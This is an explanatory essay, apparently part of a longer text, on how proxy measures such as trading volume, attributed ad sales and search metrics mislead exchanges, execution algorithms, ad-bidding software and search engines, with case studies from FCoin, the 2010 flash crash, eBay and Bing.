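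Zhang later recalled paying holders as much as 6,000 bitcoins in one day. If that was 80% of the day's fees, FCoin collected 7,500 bitcoins. At a fee of 0.1% on each side of a trade, its customers would have had to trade 3.75 million bitcoins' worth that day, equal to more than a fifth of all the bitcoins that then existed. Zhang said some of the payments were mistakes, but it is hard to believe that customers had a use for trading on anything like that scale.

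According to CoinMarketCap's *FToken price*, FCoin had released about 4.9 billion FT by 14 August. This figure includes tokens it unlocked alongside the mined ones. The price of FT eventually fell by 95%. FCoin shut down in February 2020, and Zhang announced that it could not repay customers 7,000 to 13,000 bitcoins, worth up to $125 million. *Oops. Data Error Causes Up to $125 Million Bitcoin Loss at FCoin* (Alois, 2020) reprinted his explanation. He said that the system had credited users with too many tokens and too much in dividends in mid-2018, and that FCoin had no proper back-office financial system until a year after its launch. He had then spent all his income from the exchange on buying back FT to support its price, and had persuaded colleagues to do the same. Some of the FT they bought had been credited by mistake.

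Zhang's account is unaudited, and he does not blame the reward rule. Finance Magnates' *Trans-Fee Mining Bubble Finally Popped as FCoin Goes Bankrupt* blames it, at least in its title. The rule probably contributed to both mistakes. It brought in a rush of trading, during which Zhang's exhausted engineers asked to postpone the daily dividends and he at first refused. It also gave billions of tokens to people who had reason to sell them. FCoin could create FT for nothing, so while it only handed out tokens, most of the cost fell on whoever held them when the price dropped. Once Zhang and his colleagues started buying FT back, they were paying for the earlier volume with real money.

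### How researchers look for wash trading

The bot in the example is wash trading, which means trading with oneself or with partners to create apparent activity without taking market risk. Most large exchanges stop an account from trading with itself, but a trader can open many accounts, as *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) points out.

Some markets publish which accounts made each trade, so researchers can look for trades that circle back to the account that started them. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), a study of a prediction market, flags closed loops of up to five steps between accounts, but warns that nobody has checked this method against confirmed wash trades. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) looked for three signs of wash trading in meme coins, including whether the same addresses did nearly all the buying and selling. Only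 0.69% of the suspicious activity showed all three signs, so the amount of wash trading a researcher finds depends heavily on which sign they look for.

Most cryptocurrency exchanges do not publish account names, so Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, analysed the sizes of 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence.

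One test uses Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Another relies on people's habit of trading in round amounts. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025, and no unrounded size in that range reached 3%. A third test is whether very large trades become rarer at about the same rate as in other financial markets. A program that makes up trade sizes may fail any of these tests. The licensed exchanges passed them all, while the better-known unlicensed exchanges failed about 21% of the tests and the lesser-known ones about 62%.

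To estimate how much volume was fake, Cong and colleagues compared round and unrounded trading. They used a regression, but a fixed ratio shows the idea. Suppose honest exchanges have $7 of unrounded volume for every $3 of round volume, and an unlicensed exchange reports $100 million, of which $6 million is round. At the honest ratio, that $6 million would come with $14 million of unrounded volume, so the method treats the remaining $80 million as fake. Using the regression, they estimated that wash trades made up 77.5% of volume on the unlicensed exchanges.

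When Cong and colleagues used Benford's law instead, their estimate was only 16.3%. The rounding estimate is too high if unlicensed exchanges had more honest trading by programs than licensed ones did, because programs also use unrounded sizes. Cong and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, but accept that the rounding estimate would then be an upper bound. They regard the Benford estimate as a lower bound because it misses fake trades whose first digits are spread over all nine possibilities. The true share could be far from both estimates. Binance, Huobi and OKEx followed Benford's law for every currency tested and failed few of the other tests, yet the rounding method classed more than half of their volume, on average, as wash trading.

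Neither estimate identifies individual wash trades or who made them. Customers farming rewards and an exchange faking its own trades could produce the same pattern. The figures also depend on three benchmark exchanges over four months of 2019, so they don't show how much of today's volume is fake.

### Exchanges that profit from false volume

Cong and colleagues argue that exchanges were responsible for much of the fake volume, either by trading directly or, like FCoin, by rewarding customers who traded. Exchanges had a commercial reason to inflate their volume, because CoinMarketCap, a website that many investors used to choose an exchange, ranked them almost exactly by reported volume. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange with 70% fake volume ranked more than 25 places higher than it would have on real volume alone. They also found that higher reported volume predicted more genuine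 trading a week later.

False volume brings such an exchange real customers and fees, so its objective is not misspecified. Volume is a bad proxy for the investors and ranking sites that use it to judge exchanges. Several ranking sites stopped relying on volume alone after the study began to circulate in late 2019. The Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted in a 2020 settlement to about 840,000 wash trades. The regulator alleged that its chief executive had told staff to make them, which would mean that the software did what management wanted.

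FCoin is harder to classify because its founder, Zhang, benefited greatly from the rule for a time, although the exchange later collapsed. He put his own paper gains in the first few months at $150 million to $200 million.

### Points programmes

Newer exchanges often award points for trading and later convert them into tokens. This is common among exchanges for perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. One of these exchanges, Aster, reported in a sponsored article that 527,224 wallets traded $37.7 billion during its first points campaign (Aster, 2025).

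In its second campaign, Aster gave more points for more volume and double points to takers, according to Aster's *Trade Smarter & Earn Better*. It also gave points for holding a position and for both profits and losses. A trader with two accounts could therefore take opposite positions and collect points on both, while the gain in one account cancelled the loss in the other.

Aster's reported volume reached $100 billion a day. In October 2025 DefiLlama, a website that publishes data on such exchanges, removed Aster's perpetual futures volume because it followed Binance's almost perfectly. Some correlation is normal, since the same news moves trading on both exchanges. But DefiLlama's founder said that Aster did not publish who was making and filling orders, so he could not check for wash trading (Unchained, *DeFiLlama delists Aster perp volume over data integrity concerns*). Aster's token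 fell by more than 10% in a day (The Block, *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns*, 2025).

Aster began its third campaign with the volume rule, but now bases trading points on the fees a trader pays and the liquidity a maker provides. It says that it may adjust points that traders have farmed. FCoin's reward was also proportional to fees, so switching from volume to fees is not enough to stop farming. Traders will still farm points if they expect them to be worth more than the fees. But Aster does not disclose its formula, so traders have to guess how many points a trade will earn, and points for maker orders at least reward liquidity that other customers can use.

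A fixed pool limits the damage more directly. Chaos Labs' *dydx Re-launch Rewards Explainers* describes a scheme on the exchange dYdX in which traders share $600,000 of tokens, roughly in proportion to the taker fees they pay. If others have paid $400,000 and one trader pays $100,000 by trading with itself, that trader gets a fifth of the pool, or $120,000. As more people do this, each dollar of fees earns a smaller share, and once total fees reach $600,000, it earns no more than a dollar. In August 2026 HTX offered makers 110% of their fees and takers 105%, in its own token. A trader on both sides of a trade would get back $215 for every $200 in fees. FCoin made the same mistake, but HTX's pool was fixed at $80,000, so all such traders together could gain at most about $5,600. In contract theory, the usual advice is also to cap or weaken the reward when people can inflate the measure.

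### Prosecutions of firms that sold volume

Some firms sell artificial trading volume. Gotbit called itself a market maker, but from 2018 to 2024 it used wash trades to make its clients' tokens look active, earning tens of millions of dollars. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, said in a 2019 interview that he had written code to inflate volume to get tokens listed on CoinMarketCap and larger exchanges. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison and ordered Gotbit to forfeit about $23 million and stop operating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*. Gotbit's clients got the volume they paid for, but it harmed investors who mistook it for real demand.

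Other sentences have been lighter. CLS Global had to pay $428,059 and stay out of US cryptocurrency markets for three years (U.S. Department of Justice). The founder of MyTrade pleaded guilty in October 2024 and avoided prison at his sentencing in August 2026 (Muyskens, 2026, *Crypto Platform Founder Sentenced In Wash-Trading Case*).

US prosecutors have also charged ten people from Gotbit and three other firms, after an undercover operation in which the FBI created its own tokens. Two had pleaded guilty and been sentenced by the time the IRS published *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). In May 2026 a judge sentenced a third to time served because he had played a "relatively minor role" (Eslinger, 2026, *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport*). In the indictments, prosecutors allege that the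 defendants faked trading volume and also planned to sell the tokens to investors at the inflated prices.

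## A sell order tied to market volume on 6 May 2010

Trading volume can also be a poor guide for a firm that isn't trying to raise it. Fund managers selling a large holding often sell faster when market volume rises, assuming that a busier market can absorb more. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager sold $4.1 billion of futures this way while prices were already falling. Regulators traced the start of that afternoon's "flash crash" to this order. The exchange where it traded disagreed, and researchers have since proposed other causes.

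### How algorithms execute large orders

A single order to sell a million shares would use up every nearby bid and push the price far down. Brokers therefore split large orders into many small ones, and an execution algorithm decides when to send each. The fund wants the best average price it can get without waiting so long that the market moves against it. Nobody can directly measure how well the algorithm achieves this, because the price without the order is unknown, so most algorithms follow a simpler rule.

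One common rule is a participation rate. At 10%, the algorithm sells about 1,000 shares for every 10,000 that trade. Volume is a proxy for the number of shares the market can absorb without a large fall in price. This usually works, since a market with more trading tends to have more buyers. But the rule ignores price, so an algorithm can hit its 10% exactly while selling at terrible prices. It also sets no minimum or maximum time, so the order may take all week in a quiet market and a few minutes in a very busy one.

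Another rule is to match the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. VWAP serves as a proxy for a fair price, but a large order helps to set it. If a fund sells 600,000 of the million shares traded in a day and drives the price steadily from $50 to $46, the day's average and the fund's average are both $48. The broker has matched VWAP, but the fund has received $1.2 million less than its shares were worth that morning. Implementation shortfall, which compares the fund's average price with the price when it decided to sell, would show the loss.

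A VWAP algorithm typically spreads its orders according to the pattern of volume on past days, so a sudden burst of trading may not change its schedule much. A participation algorithm instead follows volume as it happens, including the volume its own orders create.

### The order and the crash

The fund manager sold 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and are each worth $50 times the index. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where they trade, the seller was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio, so it would gain on the futures if shares fell. Reuters named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. The firm confirmed only that it was one of 250 companies active in the market that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

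Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund manager started an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

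High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first futures contracts. So did longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs also sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency firms did not want to hold their contracts and began to sell as well.

Prices fell fastest after 2:41, when E-minis lost more than 5% in under five minutes. In the last 14 seconds of the fall, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 because they were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32, or 2,600 a minute. At that rate,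 it would have used up the remaining buy orders in about 24 seconds.

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose by more than 40 index points in the next three minutes, according to a speech published by CME Group. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. By 3:08, E-minis were nearly back to their price before the drop.

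The algorithm finished the order in about 20 minutes. On the three days before, about 2.4 million E-minis had traded in each daytime session, or 5,900 a minute. Selling at 9% of that rate, the algorithm would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes. The seller had sold as many contracts in a day once before, combining manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, according to Financial Planning, a trade magazine, the trader used a pull-down menu to pick an algorithm that took only volume into account.

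### How the algorithm could speed itself up

Some of the extra speed came from heavy trading by frightened investors that day. The algorithm's own selling may also have added to it. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the regulators' findings, describes a loop in which the initial selling raised volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

A simple model shows how strong such a loop can be. Its numbers are invented, not estimates of what happened on 6 May. Other people trade B contracts a minute, whatever the algorithm does. Each contract the algorithm sells leads to k trades, including the sale itself. For example, k is 4 if a high-frequency firm buys the contract and sells it to a second firm, which sells it to a third, which sells it to a pension fund.

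When total volume V is steady, the algorithm sells 0.09V contracts a minute, and these lead to 0.09kV trades. Total volume is therefore V = B + 0.09kV, which gives

V = B/(1 − 0.09k).

The table starts from 10,000 contracts in the first minute, after which the algorithm begins to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume.

| Trades per contract sold (k) | Volume in minute 2 | Volume in minute 5 | Volume settles at | Minutes needed to sell 75,000 |
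|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,900 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 76 |
| 5 | 14,500 | 17,800 | 18,200 | 47 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 41,000 | 100,000 | 16 |
| 12 | 20,800 | 58,700 | No finite level | 11 |

At k = 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B, and at k = 10 it would reach ten times B if the order were large enough to last. When k is above about 11.1, each round of selling produces a larger one, and volume grows until the order runs out, buyers disappear or the exchange stops trading. Small changes in k matter much more near that point. Raising k from 1 to 2 increases the final volume by 11%, while raising it from 9 to 10 almost doubles it.

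The model leaves out prices, and k is unlikely to stay constant in a real market, but the model does show what is wrong with the rule. Only the pension fund in the example wants to keep the contract. The two trades among high-frequency firms double the volume, from two trades to four, without adding another buyer who intends to keep the contract, yet the algorithm responds as if the market could absorb twice as much.

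In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart. Volume and the capacity to absorb a sale usually rise together because both depend on how many people want to trade. The algorithm's own orders raised volume while using up capacity. The relation had also broken down for other reasons, since trading was very heavy in the last seconds before the pause even though almost no buy orders remained.

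### How much did the volume rule matter?

CME Group objected the day after the regulators published their report. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of those traded while the algorithm was running. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. If share of volume is the right measure, the algorithm was a minor participant and its rule can't have mattered much. CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

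Share of volume is a poor measure here because it counts contracts again each time high-frequency firms pass them back and forth. It is better to compare the order with the net selling that others had to absorb. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records of every E-mini trade to sort accounts by how they traded. While prices were falling, accounts that were building up large short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than accounts building up long ones bought. The algorithm sold about 35,000 over almost exactly the same minutes, so its sales were about as large as the imbalance. This doesn't prove that prices would have held without the algorithm, since the rest of the market would have traded differently, but it is hard to call the order minor.

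The rule may even have caused the low share, below 5%, just before the bottom. The algorithm aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would fall as trading accelerated. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the share would be only 4.5%.

CME's other objection, that more than half of the order traded while the market was rising, is harder to answer. The regulators' figures support it. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts by the time the market reached its low and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards. It therefore sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, and prices rose anyway. Fast selling alone was not enough to cause a crash. It did damage when there were few buyers, and the algorithm's rule did not take the number of buyers into account.

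Researchers also disagree about how the orders reached the market. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a data company, believes the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately against existing bids. If so, the algorithm's orders waited for buyers and pushed prices down less directly. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that found half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

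Kirilenko and colleagues studied 16 accounts of high-frequency traders, whom others have blamed for the fall. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have held the 75,000 contracts in the sell order for long at any price it would normally accept. To see if the high-frequency firms had panicked, the researchers measured how their holdings moved with prices, second by second, over the three previous days. During the fall, this relationship changed significantly for the slower market makers but not for the high-frequency firms.

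If high-frequency firms behaved as they did on any other day, the volume rule looks more important, because the sell order was what was unusual and a slower rule would have given the firms time to pass contracts on to investors who wanted them. But the firms' normal behaviour could still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether firms cancelled their buy orders.

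Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if selling pushes E-minis below the value of the underlying shares, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, so buyers in both markets absorb the selling. Their paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, presents evidence that this arbitrage broke down, which left the seller with only the buyers in one market, at great cost. An article on their work in INSEAD Knowledge adds that prices in different trading venues had moved apart just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were the first to crash. They call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, the same order under the same rule might have done far less harm on a day when arbitrage worked. The algorithm could not have detected the difference from futures volume, which was high either way.

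In April 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The CFTC said he had contributed to the crash by spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported that CME Group, which had until then maintained that the futures market did not cause the crash, offered to review any new information. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

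False sell orders can scare buyers away, so his trading might help explain why there were so few buyers. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the crash, since he had placed similar orders on many other days without one. It also doesn't make the volume rule much less to blame. Unfilled orders don't count as volume, so the algorithm would not have reacted to his directly. But if his orders prompted others to sell, volume would have risen, and the algorithm would have sold faster just after some buyers had left.

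Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). That seems right about the crash as a whole. The order was large, the market was already weak when the selling began, and the rule set how quickly the order was sold into that market. It seems unlikely that the same order would have caused the same fall if the seller had spread it over five hours.

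### Limits on the rule

A seller can use a participation rate and still limit how fast it trades. Execution algorithms now commonly accept a maximum speed and a limit price, below which they stop selling. More complex ones forecast the price impact of each order and weigh it against the risk of waiting. The 6 May seller had already taken price and time into account in an earlier programme.

Excluding an algorithm's own trades from the volume it measures only partly fixes the problem, because the algorithm can't easily exclude the trades that other firms make in response. In the model above with k = 10, excluding its own sales would cut its eventual selling pace from 9,000 contracts a minute to about 4,700, still more than five times the 900 it would sell if it responded only to the 10,000 contracts that others trade independently.

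Basing the selling rate on volume from previous days would break the loop, since today's orders cannot change it. If the algorithm had spread its order evenly from 2:32 until the session ended at 4:15, it would have sold about 730 contracts a minute. This would have been riskier for the fund, because most of its hedge would not yet have been in place if the market had kept falling. A limit price has a similar drawback for a hedger, because it stops the selling when the portfolio is losing value. On a $4.1 billion order, each 1% drop in the average price costs $41 million, and the fund has to weigh that loss against the benefit of being hedged an hour sooner.

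## Automated ad buying and attributed sales

Companies also use automated trading systems to buy advertising. When someone opens a web page or types a search, the site often auctions its advertising slots while the page loads, and advertisers' software may bid many times a second. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes the common second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins the slot and pays the runner-up's bid. Unlike a share, the slot has no resale value to the advertiser, so buying it is profitable only if the ad changes what somebody does.

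Advertisers rarely choose individual bids. According to *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026), they set limits such as a budget and a target return, for example $4 of sales per dollar spent. Software then bids to win as much value as possible within those limits. Value usually means clicks, conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions) or sales that the advertiser's records link to the ad. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which the software calculates each bid by multiplying the slot's value by a number that is the same for every slot. It raises or lowers that number to stay within the limits.

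### Which sales an ad gets credit for

Firms use attribution rules to credit sales to ads. Under last-click attribution, a firm credits the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within a set period before the purchase, often seven days. The rule does not account for what the buyer would have done without the ad. For example, someone who types a shop's name into a search engine may click the shop's ad only because it is the first link on the page.

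Suppose a firm spends $100 on ads, and its attribution rule credits them with $500 of sales. Only $80 of those sales are incremental, meaning they would not have happened without the ads. If the firm keeps 30% of each sale after the cost of the goods, the ads earn it $24 and cost $100. The firm loses $76 on the ads, while its dashboard shows a fivefold return.

Software that optimizes attributed sales tends to increase this error. Suppose that of 1,000 regular customers, 100 will buy this week without an ad and 105 with one. Of 1,000 strangers, 10 will buy without an ad and 20 with one. If everyone who buys has clicked the ad, the regulars produce 105 attributed sales and the strangers 20, so the software will pay about five times as much to reach a regular, even though the ad adds only 5 sales among the regulars and 10 among the strangers. *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*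 (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) describes the same conflict between firms and the platforms that bid for them. Firms want to reach people who respond to ads, but they usually reward platforms for reaching people likely to buy.

*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by TikTok employees, compares the number of new users credited to ads TikTok bought with the number that randomized tests showed the ads had added. In eight comparisons from two markets, attribution overstated the number of added users by 179% to 334%, which means that 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. If the same shares applied to the $500 in the example, the ads would earn the firm $35 to $54, well short of the $100 they cost.

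Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, point out that last-click attribution misses sales caused by ads that fall outside the set period. Across 2,226 randomized ad experiments at Meta, last-click figures explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in incremental conversions per dollar. They were more reliable for judging whether a campaign had cleared a threshold for success, and led to a different conclusion from the experiment in only 12% to 20% of campaigns. Last-click attribution therefore seems tolerable for deciding whether a campaign is worth running, but poor for measuring how much it achieves, which an automated buyer needs to know when it moves money between campaigns.

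### Average and marginal return

Correcting the attribution would not be enough, because most targets concern the average return on all spending, while profit depends on the marginal return, what the last dollar brings in. Suppose a firm knows exactly which sales its ads cause and again keeps 30% of each. It then breaks even on a dollar of ads that brings in $3.33 of sales.

| Daily spending | Incremental sales | Average sales per dollar | Sales per dollar on the last $1,000 | Profit |
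|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8,000 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $1,400 |
| $2,000 | $13,000 | $6.50 | $5.00 | $1,900 |
| $3,000 | $16,000 | $5.33 | $3.00 | $1,800 |
| $4,000 | $18,000 | $4.50 | $2.00 | $1,400 |
| $5,000 | $19,200 | $3.84 | $1.20 | $760 |
| $6,000 | $20,000 | $3.33 | $0.80 | $0 |

Of these levels, spending $2,000 a day earns the most profit. At $4,000, average sales per ad dollar are still $4.50, but the last $1,000 of spending brings in only $2,000 of sales, or $600 after the cost of the goods, so it reduces profit by $400. A cautious manager might set the target at the break-even return of $3.33. Software set to maximize sales subject to that target would spend $6,000 a day and leave the firm with no profit.

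The software overspends because it can use gains on cheap slots to cover losses on expensive ones. Suppose two ad slots are each worth $1.00 to the firm, but one costs 40 cents and the other $1.60. A bidder that maximizes profit would buy only the first. A bidder that maximizes value while breaking even on average would buy both, using the 60 cents gained on the first to cover the 60 cents lost on the second. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that in auctions that extend the second-price rule to many items, bidding exactly what each slot is worth always gives the highest profit but typically doesn't maximize value under a return target.

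*HOB* (2025) proves that as an advertiser scales up its bids, total value never falls and the average return never rises. The firm in the table could therefore stop the software at the right level of spending by setting a target average return of $6.50. But the right target depends on how quickly returns decline, so it would change whenever rivals bid differently or customers' habits shifted.

### eBay turns off its ads

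The best-known test of attributed sales took place at eBay in 2012. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports several large field experiments in which eBay stopped buying search ads and measured the effect on sales.

In the first experiment, eBay stopped advertising on Microsoft's search engine to people who searched for its name. Daily clicks from that engine to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards, according to the supplement by Blake and colleagues. Some of this drop was seasonal. eBay had kept buying the same ads on Google, and when the researchers used Google's traffic as a control, the estimated loss shrank to about 0.5%. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad used the free link to eBay instead.

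Ads on other searches, such as searches for a type of product, had a better chance of reaching people who weren't already looking for eBay. To test these ads, eBay turned off its Google ads in about 30% of the 210 U.S. market areas and compared sales there with sales in similar areas where the ads continued. The researchers estimated that the ads raised sales by 0.66%, which was not statistically significant.

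They then compared this result with what an analyst would have concluded without an experiment. A regression of sales on ad spending gave a return of more than 4,100%, and controls for date and region reduced it to about 1,600%. The experiment gave a return of −63%, so each dollar of ads brought back about 37 cents. The 95% confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the ads may have almost paid for themselves, but their return was far below either regression estimate. The regression estimates were so high because eBay paid by the click, so its sales and its ad spending both rose on days and in places where many people wanted to shop.

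The ads did influence new customers and people who seldom used eBay. But frequent customers accounted for most of the cost, and the ads did not change how much they bought. An average return can therefore hide both good and bad spending, and eBay might have earned a profit on ads shown only to new customers, if it could have identified them.

These results may not hold for every advertiser. eBay was already famous, and its free links appeared near the top of many searches. If a little-known shop stopped its ads, many customers would never find it, and rivals might buy ads on its name. The experiments also measured short-run sales, so they capture little of the value of a new customer who comes back for years. The bias in the non-experimental estimates probably applies to other advertisers too, because people search for things they already mean to buy, whoever is advertising.

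### The Bing fault

The search engine that sells the ads also uses proxy objectives. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's Bing in which a software bug gave some users very poor search results. These users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue than users who got the normal results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of its main long-term goals, so the bug counted as a large improvement by these measures.

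Both numbers rose because the search engine had become worse. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more useful relative to the results. The paper compares this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money at first, and then loses customers.

They split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

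A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Better results should bring people back for more sessions, but they should also let people finish a task in fewer queries. The total number of queries therefore combines the number of sessions, which Bing wants to raise, with the number of queries per session, which it usually wants to lower. A short test mostly measures the change in queries per session, because people need time to change their habits. If the faulty version had gone to everyone and each session had kept earning as much, a 23% fall in sessions would have cancelled a 30% rise in revenue. A 9% fall would have cancelled the extra queries.

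Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments, and wanted to raise revenue without reducing sessions. They also warn firms that bid for search ads against valuing a click by how many queries the visitor later makes on their site, because those firms would pay more for visitors who can't find what they came for.

### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution*, proposed that advertisers bid on an ad's causal effect. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad*, worked out how software could learn to do this in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the highest rival bid, m. If an advertiser earns v₁ from a search when it wins the slot and v₀ when it loses, winning is worth v₁ − v₀ − m more than losing. The best bid is therefore v₁ − v₀, but existing software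 often bids v₁.

Suppose a cat food brand with loyal buyers makes an average profit of 60 cents from a search when its ad appears and 50 cents when it doesn't. Most of these buyers scroll down to the brand anyway, so the ad is worth only 10 cents. If the highest rival bid is 40 cents, software that bids 60 cents wins the slot for 40 cents and records a gain of 20 cents, although the brand is 30 cents worse off than if it had lost. If the brand used sales revenue instead of profit, then at a 30% margin it would bid more than three times too much, even if it counted only the sales the ad caused.

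Nobody sees both v₁ and v₀ for the same search, so Wen and colleagues estimate the difference from many auctions, some won and some lost. They prove that their method's average shortfall per auction, compared with a bidder that knew each ad's typical effect, shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the effect is a linear function of known features and that rival bids follow a stable pattern. It also leaves out budgets, which most advertisers have.

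There is less evidence from live systems. In a five-day test, the bidding program in *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) won 8.0% more conversions than another bidding program while spending 0.8% more in campaigns without a cost target. But the test had no group that went without ads, so it didn't measure how many of the conversions the ads caused. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) describes a retailer's test of a bidding model meant to raise long-term profit while spending the same amount. The analysis found a higher click-through rate, which is another proxy.

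*Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring profit, although it concerns how a shopping platform divides its marketing money, not how it bids. In a 14-day test on a pool of 300,000 items, the platform based spending on estimated incremental effects. Orders rose by 3.5% and marketing costs fell by 2.5%, but the value of sales fell by 2.6%. The profit margin rose by 1.42 percentage points, enough to raise total profit unless the margin had started above about 52%. A manager who judged the method on sales value would have rejected it. The result needs repeating because the paper's text instead gives the rise in margin as 3.26 points, and the confidence interval for costs does not contain the estimate.

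At TikTok, Li and colleagues used experiments to correct the daily attribution figures, and staff moved ad spending according to the corrected figures. The share of credited users who would have joined anyway then fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the drop the correction caused. The system also counts new users rather than their value, so TikTok could do better on this measure and still pay more for a user than that user is worth.

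### Platforms that measure their own ads

The company that sells the ads often also measures how well they work. Meta uses its own logs to calculate the results of experiments that advertisers run on its platform, as *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains. Meta also sells a form of attribution meant to count only incremental conversions, and reported that using it raised incremental conversions by an average of 46% in Meta's own tests, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Google announced in *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) that it had cut the minimum spending for its incrementality tests from about $100,000 to $5,000.

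Cheaper tests help advertisers, and a randomized test is better evidence than attribution even when the platform selling the ads runs it. But the platform loses revenue if a test persuades an advertiser to spend less. A working paper summarized by ARF, an advertising research body, models this conflict and finds that platforms may rationally discourage experiments even when the results would lead to a better use of the ad slots. Academic studies are not fully independent either. The study of Meta's experiments has three authors. One works at Meta, and Gordon and colleagues disclose that the other two were once part-time employees there and now also hold positions at Amazon. An advertiser with enough sales can avoid relying on the platform's figures by turning off its ads in some regions and counting its own sales, as eBay did.

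## Forecast accuracy as the training target

A program that bids for ads has to estimate what a slot is worth, and most programs that trade stocks or currencies also start from a forecast. Engineers usually build these programs in two steps. First they train a model to predict the next price or return, adjusting it until its errors on past data are small. Then they add a separate rule that turns each prediction into a trade, for example by buying whenever the predicted rise is more than 0.2%. The model is trained for accuracy without regard to how the rule uses its predictions, and the firm assumes that a more accurate model will earn more.

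A trader with perfect forecasts would earn more than anyone else, so it is reasonable up to a point to assume that more accurate forecasts bring more profit. But real forecasts contain errors, and some errors cost far more than others.

### Why accuracy and profit part

Suppose two models each trade the same sum every day for ten days. The first is right on eight days, gaining 0.5% on each, and loses 3% on each of the other two, so it is 80% accurate but loses 2% in total. The second is right on four days, gaining 3% on each, and loses 0.5% on each of the other six, so it is 40% accurate but gains 9% in total.

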